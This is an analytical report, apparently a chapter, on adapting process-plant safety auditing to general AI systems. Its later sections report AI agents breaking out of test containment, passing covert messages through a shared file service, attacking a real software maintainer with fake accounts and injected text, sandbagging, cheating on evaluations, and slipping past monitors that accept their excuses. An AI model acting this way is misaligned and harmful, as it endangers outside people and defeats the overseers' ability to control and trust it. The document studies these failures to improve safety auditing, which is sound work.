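| Wider range of permitted actions | Hazard study, proofs of limits, staged commissioning |
| New product or feed outside the operating envelope | All of the above, after a check of the training data |
| New fallback PID settings | Handover at several levels and flows |

A plant also needs a tested way to return to an earlier controller. Engineers should store the old weights together with the input scaling, limits and software as one version, because the controller depends on all of them, and practise restoring it. If the change was a new valve, the old network may no longer suit the plant, and the safe fallback is the PID controller, retuned if necessary.

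### Retraining daily or freezing the model

The cooling trials retrained their models every day. Daily retraining lets a controller follow the seasons and gradual wear, whereas a frozen one gets steadily less accurate until somebody replaces it. But each version builds up at most 24 hours of operating history, so the auditor has to rely on the retraining process and the automatic tests that determine whether a version enters service.

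Suppose one new version in 200 has a dangerous fault, and the tests catch 95 per cent of these. Daily retraining then puts a faulty version into service about once in 11 years. Quarterly retraining does so about once in 1,000 years, but that version runs for three months instead of a day. Either way, the controller is faulty for about 1 hour in 4,000. Daily retraining is therefore much worse for faults that do damage within hours, and about equal for faults that matter only in a rare upset. Quarterly retraining also leaves people time to examine each version, which should raise the share of faults they catch.

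Daily retraining can also hide a slow fault. Suppose the tank's gauge drifts 1 centimetre lower each day. A monitor that compares today's data with yesterday's detects almost no change, and each new model learns the latest readings as normal. After 80 days, a controller that holds the reading at 2 metres is holding the actual level at 2.8 metres, the interlock's limit. The plant should keep a fixed reference set and compare every new version with it as well as with the previous version. A reasonable compromise is to retrain often but leave new versions running alongside the approved one, without control of the plant, until someone approves the switch.

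### The EU's draft rules for medicines

*Annex 22* is a draft addition to the EU's rules on good manufacturing practice (GMP). Inspectors at the European Medicines Agency (EMA) wrote it with PIC/S, an international association of medicines inspectorates. It covers models in critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. These models would have to be static, so they don't learn during use, and deterministic, so identical inputs always give identical outputs.

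A policy could meet both conditions if it is frozen, but not if it retrains itself daily. The compressed-air controller would be borderline, because it is deterministic only if its memory counts as part of the input.

The draft requires test data that nobody used in development. If a company splits the test data from a larger pool, it must do so before training starts, and the developers must never have had access to the test portion. PIC/S adds that the same physical object should not normally appear in both training and the final test. That rule would have prevented the inflated scores of bearing models that were tested on bearings from their training data. The model must also perform at least as well as the process it replaces. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, points out that most companies have never measured the error rate of the people now doing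 the job.

During testing, the system should record which features contributed to each decision, using methods such as SHAP where applicable, and reviewers must check that those features make sense before they approve the results. The draft does not require the SHAP baseline, and the scores are hard to interpret without it. Once a model is in service, the company must monitor its performance and check its inputs for drift. The company must also assess whether any change to the model, the system or the process requires retesting, and justify a decision not to retest.

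Under the draft, generative AI, including large language models, "should not be used in critical GMP applications". In other applications, qualified staff must be responsible for checking that the output is suitable. The draft presents this exclusion as following from the two conditions, but a language model with fixed weights that always picks the most probable next word could in principle satisfy both. Drapeau gives two stronger reasons for caution: a company usually can't show that its test cases were absent from a language model's training data, and a supplier may change the model without the company noticing.

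The main objection in the consultation, which ran from July to October 2025, was to this exclusion. *LFF's Statement to the European Medicines Agency regarding Annex 22*, from the life sciences consortium LifeFactFuture, opposes "blanket bans" and asks for case-by-case evaluation. The International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE, 2025) wants the rules to permit learning, probabilistic and generative models in critical applications if companies evaluate them rigorously. It also argues that splitting applications into critical and non-critical ignores degrees of risk. This criticism is fair, and the Japanese guideline shows that regulators can use more than two grades.

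ISPE also wants to delete the detailed instructions for keeping test data separate and keep only the principle. The leakage in the bearing studies is a good argument against this, since the researchers presumably knew the principle. ISPE has the better case on human review. The draft suggests that people may need to check every output when a company has tested the model less, but ISPE prefers automated monitoring that sends unusual results to experts. At the manufacturer with the grading tool, people approved every output, and only the comparison across sites revealed the error.

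The objections have had some effect. EMA (2026) counted about 1,300 comments and said in February that it expected to publish the final document by the end of the year. *European GMP Regulations* (Paris, 2026) reports that the drafting group had finished reviewing the comments by April. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* (2026) describes a workshop on 30 June and 1 July about whether safeguards could make generative AI acceptable, and whether those safeguards would still work after a model update. EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) sets a target of the last quarter of 2026 for sending a final text to the European Commission, a step before publication. On 4 November, Pharmaceutical Online still described Annex 22 as a consultation draft, so companies can't yet know whether the final text will keep the exclusion.

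### Near misses

The process industries also learn from accidents that almost happened. The US process safety rule requires plants to investigate any incident that "could reasonably have resulted in" a catastrophic release, and to start within 48 hours. The American Petroleum Institute's system of safety indicators also counts milder events, such as demands on safety systems and excursions beyond safe operating limits.

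These triggers are physical events, so they catch a model error only if the error causes one. The plant has an event to report if the tank's controller drives the level to 2.8 metres and trips the interlock, but there may be no report if an operator sees the level climbing and takes over at 2.4 metres. Even when there is a report, the investigator may record the cause as a frozen gauge and never ask how the controller responded to it.

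A plant can close part of this gap by having software log every filter override, manual takeover and input outside the training range. Each entry should include the model version, the last hour of inputs, the action the controller proposed and the action that reached the valve. Engineers can then replay each event in the simulator without the intervention. If 2 of 15 overrides would have ended above 2.8 metres, engineers should investigate those 2 fully. Automatic logging also avoids a problem with voluntary reports, whose number may fall only because people have stopped filling in forms.

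Logging interventions can't catch errors that nobody corrects. The packaging site's low grades would have produced no entries, because staff approved them all. To find such errors, a plant has to have people grade a random sample of cases without seeing the model's answer, then compare the results by site, product and shift.

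## Audit practices that carry over to general AI systems

Whether a practice from the plant works on a general AI system depends on why it works in the plant. For example, an interlock is reliable partly because the tank's controller can't tamper with the level switch, but a capable AI agent might be able to. Auditors therefore need to identify the condition each practice relies on and check whether a general AI system meets it.

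### Safeguards outside the model

An interlock protects the tank because the controller can't reach the interlock and its faults arise by chance. Both conditions may fail for a frontier model, one of the most capable general models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how, in July 2026, the company's models got past the controls isolating them during cybersecurity tests. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the tests, but nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

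日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, explains how the models did it. They wrote files to an internal service that supplies software packages. Agents that OpenAI had isolated from one another used these files to exchange messages, and they reached the internet through the same service. Two barriers therefore failed through one shared component, much as a frozen gauge can disable both an alarm and an interlock. In the earlier formula for shared failures, $s$ was the probability that the gauge happened to be broken. When a model searches for the shared weakness, $s$ depends on the model's skill and can approach 1 even if the component has run for years without a fault.

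OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes the company's current safeguards. Frontier models now train without live internet access. They run in sandboxes that limit what a program can access, inside virtual machines, behind a network boundary around the whole computing cluster. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models continually try to break out. A system called Control Room can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It acts where the model runs, so it works regardless of what program a researcher has written. If Control Room fails, the output also stops. Many industrial interlocks work the same way, moving a valve to its safe position when they lose power.

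The 35 seconds cover only the last part of the response. On 20 September, an agent working on a training task sent questions to an outside chatbot by exploiting a faulty setting in DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses. According to 日本時事新聞, monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the case 3 minutes later, but the work did not stop for 2.5 hours. A month earlier, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had set a rule for likely breaches of a critical security boundary. Under that rule, staff should pause the activity if they can't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. If the rule covered this alert, stopping the work took about five times as long as the rule allows.

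OpenAI now pauses work automatically when a monitor detects internet access, which removes the slowest step. But detection can still take minutes, and an agent can send out a confidential file in seconds. The pause limits how long a breach lasts, so isolation still has to prevent the first harmful action. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

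The company expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defence against other models. Under the Japanese plant-safety guideline, this arrangement would earn little safety credit, because several networks working together count as a single component. An auditor should ask which barriers would still stop an attack that every AI monitor missed.

External safeguards therefore carry over to general AI systems, but they need a different kind of testing. A plant tests its interlock for wear, while an AI developer has to test its safeguards against an attacker at least as capable as the model they contain, and repeat the tests whenever a stronger model comes out.

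### Could a hazard analysis have found the gap?

A HAZOP team can finish its list because only a few quantities in a tank can go wrong. Drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) concludes that this condition does not hold for frontier AI, which has general-purpose abilities and works in open-ended settings. It also notes that the EU's code of practice for such models calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining the term.

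Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method from aviation and other high-hazard industries, shortens the list of possible failures by starting from the commands that people and machines can give, which are far fewer than the ways to fail. For each command, the analyst asks what happens if it is missing, is wrong, comes at the wrong time, lasts too long or stops too soon. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies the method to a hypothetical AI company where an untrusted agent runs experiments on confidential code. One entry in the analysis is a shutdown command that comes too late after the agent tries to send code out. In another, the agent keeps notes in a file store to get around the memory resets between its tasks.

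Both entries resemble what later happened at OpenAI, where isolated agents left each other messages in a file service and a stop took 2.5 hours. This is encouraging, but a long list of possible errors is likely to match some later incident. In a fairer test, a team would analyse a real system, seal its list, and check a year later how many of the incidents since then were on it.

Nobody seems to have published such a trial on a frontier model. The nearest example Mylius cites is a Google pilot on the reliability of an online service, in which two engineers working part-time for five months found defects. Google judged that finding these defects earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That is a good result for a small effort, although it rests on Google's own judgement in hindsight. In frontier developers' published safety frameworks, Mylius found mentions of workshops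 and expert discussions but no systematic method of finding hazards.

Probabilistic risk assessment, which includes the arithmetic of protection layers, needs more adaptation. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) proposes a version that doesn't depend on historical failure rates. As Jackson and colleagues describe it, assessors go through a system's capabilities, its knowledge, the actions it can take and the areas of life it can affect. They trace paths from each to possible harm and place every risk in a band, recording their assumptions. When nobody has the failure rates to multiply, a band avoids the false precision of a figure such as 0.0001 accidents per year. But two teams could put the same risk in different bands, with no accident record to show which was right.

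### Authority in stages

Staged commissioning works in a plant because the early stages are nearly harmless. For example, a policy that overflows a simulated tank does no damage. The early stages of developing general AI systems are not as harmless, since the July and September breaches both happened during research, before the models involved had outside users.

OpenAI's November document divides a model's life into three stages, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. In the table, alignment means training a model to behave as its developers intend, and classifiers are programs that detect and block dangerous requests or actions.

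| Stage | What the model can reach | Safeguards OpenAI mainly relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated computers | Containment and monitoring |
| Use by employees | The internet, staff messages, source code and internal systems | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| Public release | Systems that outside users connect it to | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation |

On the example tank, each stage gives the controller a little more of the same authority. By contrast, when OpenAI lets its employees use a model, the company trusts the model's behaviour instead of containing it, and gives it access to the company's own source code and infrastructure. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI treats this step as a large change in risk. Before taking it, the company tests whether the model tries to get round security restrictions, and replays records of past programming work to see how the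 model would have acted.

The standard for passing is less clear than it would be for a valve. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, the company holds back a model with a High level of dangerous capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. So the people who decide whether the evidence is good enough also run the business that benefits from a release. The reviews do sometimes delay models. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

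Trouble-free use at one stage may also be weak evidence about the next, because the next stage can be much larger. If employees complete a million sessions without a serious breach, the true rate could still be 3 per million, by the same formula as for the distillation column. At that rate, 100 million public sessions a day would produce 300 breaches a day, and some members of the public will be trying to cause them.

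These reviews could be made stricter with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For the tank, the top claim might be that it will overflow less than once in 100,000 years, supported by claims about the valve, the alarm and the interlock, each with test results. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power is hard, because each new level of capability brings unplanned complexity.

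A safety case is only as complete as the list of hazards it is based on. Mylius argues that without a systematic search for hazards, no safety case can give high confidence that it has missed nothing important. Mylius also cites the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks AI companies are unlikely to produce high-assurance safety cases because it is so hard to secure the models and to rule out that one is scheming against its developers. A weaker safety case can still be useful if it forces the company to write down which claims have no evidence.

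Staging therefore carries over, but the first stage has to begin before training, with containment already built and tested. OpenAI did something like this in August, when it put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold and used smaller runs to test its safeguards and the models' behaviour.

### Testing again after a change

Plant staff can decide which tests to repeat because they can list what changed, and because most controllers give the same action for the same input. Language models are harder to retest because it is harder to list what changed, and because the same input can produce different outputs.

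A change that looks trivial can alter a model's behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that had to explain a short program containing a function with inputs named "max" and "min". The model misstated the function's range in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", which doesn't change what the program computes. A plant engineer would call the renaming a like-for-like replacement. For a general AI system, the list of changes should include changes to the standing instructions, connected tools, permissions and data sources, as well as the weights.

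Each test also needs many runs, because a language model's output usually varies from one run to the next. If a model deletes the wrong file in 2 per cent of runs, one clean run is almost no evidence that the fault is absent. It takes about 150 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

Unlike reactor operators, AI developers can often restore a digital environment to its exact earlier state and let the model act in it again. In July 2026, after changing its monitoring, OpenAI replayed a small set of internal cases in which a model had taken unintended actions. The new safeguards caught considerably more of these actions, and the company judged all the missed ones to be low in severity.

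This result is limited because the safeguards were tested only on situations that OpenAI already knew about when it introduced them, which is like checking a bearing model on bearings from its training data. The severity grades are also debatable. OpenAI graded one case as low severity even though the model connected to other running machines without a good reason and tried but failed to reach machines belonging to other employees. In a plant, a failed attempt to pass a barrier would be a near miss worth investigating. An auditor should ask for a second set of cases that the designers haven't seen, and have someone else grade the misses.

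Company policies tend to set fixed times for testing. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists evaluations before deployment, during training and after deployment. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* describes a rule closer to management of change: OpenAI must update its documentation if a model's capabilities change materially or new integrations raise risk. But someone has to decide whether a change is material before running the test that would show it. Repeat testing carries over to general AI systems if developers widen the list of changes that trigger it and run each test many times. Running automated tests that need little compute after every change would avoid most arguments about which changes are material.

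### Reporting incidents and near misses

Near-miss reporting depends on events that people can recognise without knowing why the controller acted as it did, such as a level of 2.8 metres. General AI systems produce many such events, including blocked connections, refused permissions and files in the wrong place, and software can record them all. All of this practice carries over, though it still misses errors that nobody notices.

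OpenAI's incident policy, as 日本時事新聞 describes it, has the main features of an industrial plant's. The company investigates any safeguard failure, whether or not it caused harm, and looks for incidents as well as taking reports. Any employee can propose an incident for publication, and the Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements. Although the September breach did little apparent harm, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October, added blocks in two independent layers and published the timings. After the July breach, it brought in the security firm CrowdStrike as an outside adviser, and the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research published their own investigations.

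The July case also shows that a near miss can first look like an ordinary service failure. The file service that the agents were misusing became unstable and stopped on 4 July, and the security response began the next day. Simply restarting the service would have fixed the symptom but left the agents' route to the internet open.

General AI mostly lacks an outside body with the power to see every report. OpenAI publishes incidents when it considers this possible and appropriate, so it could publish selectively. According to a notice in EconoTimes, California sued the company in November 2026, alleging at least 80 incidents in which OpenAI's agents escaped testing environments. Nobody outside the company can tell whether 80 is a high rate without knowing how many tests it ran. A regulator would need every developer to report, in the same format, the number of runs, the number of barrier failures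 and how long each failure lasted.

### Trying the auditor's tools on a known defect

Planting a fault in a copy of a controller is a good test of an explanation method only if the fault resembles real ones and the auditor can confirm that it is there.

Marks and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to language models in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scores answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. Three of the four teams that audited the model worked out its hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Four teams are too small a sample for comparing methods, and a team can't repeat the exercise once it knows the answer.

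Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and trained them not to admit the behaviour. An AI investigator, a small Claude model, examined every model 16 times with each tool. It made ten guesses per attempt, and an attempt succeeded if any guess was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful attempts (%) |
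|---|---|
| None | 35.5 |
| Having the model continue raw text, with many automatic prompts | 58.0 |
| Having the model write the user's next message, with many automatic prompts | 53.2 |
| Choosing the first words of the model's reply, with many automatic prompts | 51.6 |
| Reports from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9 |
| Adjusting the model's internal signals towards honesty | 22.3 |

The investigator performed worse with two of these tools. Models adjusted towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have, which led the investigator to pursue false leads. It also neglected good tools, never using a basic version of text continuation in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. As with heatmaps for factory inspectors, the test has to cover the tool and its user together.

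How the researchers planted the defect affected the investigator's success as much as the choice of tool. Across all tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3 per cent of attempts on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from written descriptions. It succeeded in 22.2 per cent on the hardest group, which had learned their behaviour from examples and had been trained more strongly to conceal it. On that group, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

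Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, did slightly better with a small add-on that makes a model describe its own behaviours. Trained on hundreds of models with known behaviours, it reached 59 per cent on the same benchmark, against 53 for the next-best method in their comparison. Sheshadri and colleagues report 58 for text continuation, so the real lead may be about one point. On a copy of the Marks model, the add-on revealed 16 of 52 planted behaviours but never the objective behind them, which an auditor relying on it could therefore miss.

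These tests measure how often a tool finds a defect that exists, but they are less informative about false alarms. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, tested for false alarms by including healthy models. Auditors received five models without knowing that two were sandbagging, or hiding their true abilities in tests. After 160 hours, the auditors had flagged all three healthy models and missed one of the two sandbaggers, so they had classified only one model correctly. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly, one fewer than if they had called every model healthy.

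| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Reading transcripts and varying the prompts | Missed sandbagging and raised false alarms |
| Detectors of deception in the model's internal signals | Correctly flagged one sandbagger, but odd habits such as double negatives set them off |
| Training on one correct answer to the test | Restored full performance in both sandbaggers, but also improved some healthy models |

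Training is useful even though it was a poor way to detect sandbagging. If training on a single example restores a model's full performance, a developer who wants to know what the model can do may not need to prove that it was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues warn that models with deliberately installed sandbagging may be easier to restore than models that develop it themselves.

Confirming that the defect is present also takes work. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models before testing a new method on them. To pass, a model had to show its planted behaviour in more than half of its responses to suitable prompts, and clearly more often than an unmodified model did. Only seven passed. The method then worked on all seven, but with so few models, that result is consistent with a true success rate as low as 65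 per cent. When a tool fails on a model that hasn't been screened this way, the tool may be poor, or the planted behaviour may be weak or absent.

The biggest doubt is whether planted defects resemble natural ones. Karvonen and colleagues tested three interpretability tools, which had helped in earlier tests with planted behaviours, on thousands of odd behaviours that models had picked up by themselves. An AI predictor had to judge whether a given change to the prompt would change the behaviour. None of the tools improved its predictions compared with reading the transcript alone, and this held for two target models and predictors from three companies. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but for one tool they included the causal link between the two in only 0.6 per cent of the cases where it existed.

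The tools may still be useful in an audit, because predicting the effect of an edited prompt is a different task from uncovering a hidden objective. But success on planted defects doesn't guarantee success on natural ones. Known-defect testing therefore carries over with some changes. The auditor should plant defects in several ways, include models without defects, and add natural behaviours whose causes are known from experiments. The auditor can then drop any tool that fails on planted defects and test the rest on the natural behaviours.

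### Do these procedures reduce risk or only produce documents?

A sceptical developer could object, with good reason, that borrowed procedures produce documents without any measured drop in risk. Google's figure of four incidents is an estimate made in hindsight, and no study has compared breach rates at AI developers with and without hazard analysis or safety cases. OpenAI had published its *Preparedness Framework* more than a year before its models broke into Hugging Face's systems. A plant's safety case draws on decades of failure data for valves and switches, which AI developers don't get by copying its format.

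The reply to this objection is that the better procedures produce measurements. People outside OpenAI now know that the September breach went unnoticed for up to 15 minutes and was not stopped for 2.5 hours, so they can check whether the next one is noticed and stopped sooner. In July, by contrast, the security response began only after the misused service had failed. Two incidents prove little, especially since the September breach was much smaller, but this is the kind of comparison needed to answer the objection.

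Drills could provide far more data than waiting for incidents. Suppose a developer stages 100 escapes and its monitors miss 20, then changes its safeguards, stages 100 new ones of similar difficulty and misses 5. A safety case could cite this as a measured improvement against the staged attacks. The drills would be more convincing if outsiders designed them. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company. If their reports give miss rates and stopping times, the objection will be much weaker for containment and monitoring, but it will remain strong for risk bands and written arguments that no drill can check.

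## Audit practices that do not carry over

Many plant audit practices depend on facts that stay fixed whatever the controller does, such as the geometry of a bearing or the travel of a valve. There are few such facts about general AI systems. Much of the best evidence on what goes wrong without them comes from a July 2026 incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body.

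In a UK AISI exercise, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs, it took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project, created several fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it, and planted text meant to hijack other AI coding assistants. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

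Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed that run from just before the model submitted the code, using a simulator in place of the internet. They also tested eight models in 100 invented scenarios where a similar attack was possible.

### Explanations without a physical check

A crack in the outer ring of the CWRU bearing produces knocks at about 107.5 Hz regardless of a network's output, so an engineer can test an explanation against that frequency without knowing the diagnosis. Most explanations a language model gives of its own reasoning have no such independent check. When AISI asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was a real person, it often answered that the maintainer was part of the exercise. In about 90 per cent of its answers, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the maintainer's project. The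 file is not evidence either way, because real developers also use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 invalid arguments of this kind, and every one they observed favoured the conclusion that let the attack continue. They call this motivated reasoning, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also names motivated reasoning as a cause of such incidents.

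The investigators knew that the maintainer was real, but an auditor reading an ordinary transcript might not. The best substitute for checking a stated reason against a physical law is to change that reason experimentally and see whether the behaviour changes. AISI added facts to the model's notes showing that the maintainer was real and had nothing to do with the exercise. As AISI added more facts, the model more often answered correctly that an attack would harm a real person, but it attacked just as often. Its stated belief therefore seems to have had little influence on its actions. Such an experiment is slow and tests only one explanation of one decision.

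Training can also change an explanation without improving the behaviour behind it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Shortcut-related words became 61 per cent less frequent, while shortcut-related features in the model's solutions became 26 per cent more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. These figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

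If those features track the number of shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts at the end of the run for every 100 at the start. The number mentioned in the reasoning fell from about 89 to 80, while the number not mentioned rose from about 11 to 46. An auditor who counted only the mentions would have reported a small improvement. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning, the mentions stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline. The run was small and did not produce a model that Google released.

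Accidents like this also happen in the training of frontier models. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) disclosed that a technical error had given the reward code access to Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning in about 8 per cent of reinforcement learning episodes. An auditor who plans to rely on written reasoning should ask whether any reward ever depended on it, including by mistake.

### Inputs and actions without limits

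In a hazard study, a team can assume that the tank's controller will behave as badly as possible, because the valve can only move between shut and open. A team could not write down the worst case in the same way for an agent with internet access. For example, few hazard studies of a cybersecurity exercise would have listed the possibility that the agent would open fake accounts to pressure a stranger.

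The inputs are just as hard to cover. CERN could test all 273,921 inputs of its cooling-tower network in under five minutes, but a 100-word message drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 has $10^{400}$ possible versions. An agent also writes part of its own input, because during long tasks it periodically replaces its history with a summary. Mythos 5's summary described real people with words such as "persona" and "sim", and an early mistake then reached every later step as if it were an established fact.

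Testers can restore some limits by removing actions, and AISI no longer enables internet access by default in its cyber tests. But the equipment has to enforce the limits that the instructions state. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the year's incidents had different technical causes, and that "the common failure was that they weren't being monitored."

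### Requirements that stay incomplete

The tank's main requirement can be stated in one line: the level stays below 2.8 metres while the inflow is between 9 and 11 litres per second. For AISI's exercise, the equivalent might be "retrieve the data without attacking anyone outside the exercise". But no list of forbidden targets could name everyone outside the exercise, and in a few answers Mythos 5 treated the maintainer's absence from the list as a sign that the maintainer was a permitted target.

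With about four clarifications in its notes, the model answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, but even with 16 it attacked in all 25 runs. After AISI added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model attacked in 3 of 25. The instruction had a large effect, and it might have worked better in the user's request than in the model's notes. But an interlock that failed on 3 of 25 demands would not meet even SIL 1, and with so few runs the true attack rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 31 per cent.

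A scoring rule is also a written requirement, and models exploit gaps in it. UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Constantin (2026) adds in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that most of the five models tested would not admit to cheating when asked.

Engineers can't write a complete requirement for "be helpful and harm nobody", because people disagree about what counts as harm and because whether an action is harmful depends on facts the engineers can't foresee. They can still write complete requirements for narrow parts of a general system, such as the addresses it may contact or the files it may change.

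### Failure rates that jump between versions

Plant operators can estimate how often a valve sticks from the records of similar valves because they wear in much the same way. But successive AI models from one company can behave very differently. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in AISI's 100 scenarios, and the main reason stated in its written reasoning when it did not.

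| Model | Runs | Attempted delivery (%) | Main reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60 | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32 | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8 | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7 | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1 | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3 | Out of scope or harmful |
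| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0 | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0 | Practical obstacles |

Suppose an auditor had tested GPT-5.5 and used its clean record to approve its successors. By the formula for trouble-free running, 500 clean runs would put the failure rate below 0.6 per cent, or below 3 per cent if the five repeats of each scenario add no information. But GPT-5.6 Sol attacked in 7 per cent of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent.

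The auditor could have seen a warning in the last column. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because the attack was difficult, so a more capable model might go further. A record of safe behaviour is stronger evidence if the model had an easy opportunity to misbehave and declined it. Opus 4.8's rate may also be too low, because 153 of its 200 runs ended early when the model reached the limit on how much text it could process.

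Even for a single version, the failure rate depends on the mix of tasks. Users choose that mix, and attackers can pick tasks to make the system fail. An auditor can report how often a given version failed on a given set of tasks. Multiplying that rate by an expected number of uses, as in layer-of-protection analysis, has no sound basis once the version or the tasks change.

### Monitors that accept the same excuses

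AI developers often use one language model to monitor another. This works well if the two models have different blind spots, but AISI's results suggest that related models share them. Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Mythos 5 gave invalid arguments at different overall rates, but their most common arguments tended to be the same. A monitor built on Opus 5 might therefore fail to flag Mythos 5's excuses. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that, in a similar incident, its own monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour because the model's reasoning justified it. Monitors also often have no admission to catch, since between 43 and 89 per cent of the attacking runs in AISI's replay, depending on the model, never mentioned harm to real people or systems.

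The formula for two safeguards with a shared gauge applies here too. Suppose a monitor misses 5 per cent of the attacks in a drill. If 40 per cent of real attacks come with a justification that also persuades the monitor, it will miss

$$0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.05 = 43\%$$

of them. The drill reveals this only if its designers include attacks that the attacking model sincerely presents as legitimate.

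An audit can also miss problems when a model helps judge its own behaviour. AISI used Opus 5 to run the simulations and to classify every model's behaviour, including its own. Anthropic first used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts for incidents, but the search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff noticed these while assembling records for METR and found a fourth incident among them. Anthropic then filtered 481 million transcripts for signs such as public web addresses and had Claude review the 9.2 million that remained. This search found all four known incidents again and no others as serious. That is reassuring about incidents like those four, but less so about any kind that Claude tends to excuse.

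UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the first warning came when the security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving the research systems. This warning did not depend on a model's judgement, and a model's arguments cannot change a network meter's readings. An auditor should therefore look for at least one alarm of this kind, and for human review of a random sample that no model selected.

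### Models that recognise a test

A valve controller receives only a level and an inflow, which don't indicate whether the tank is real. A controller may exploit errors in its simulator, but it can't behave well during an inspection and badly afterwards unless someone builds it to. General models can pick up many clues about their situation. In an experiment that AISI described in April 2026, an agent in a sandbox worked out the institute's name, inferred who one of its operators was and reconstructed part of its research history.

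A model's recognition that it is being tested can bias the result in either direction. A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may attack because it expects no harm, which makes it look worse than it would be in use. In 89 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning included a statement that its tool results were fabricated, and AISI left the model out of the main replay for this reason. A model that thinks someone is testing its alignment may behave better than it would in use.

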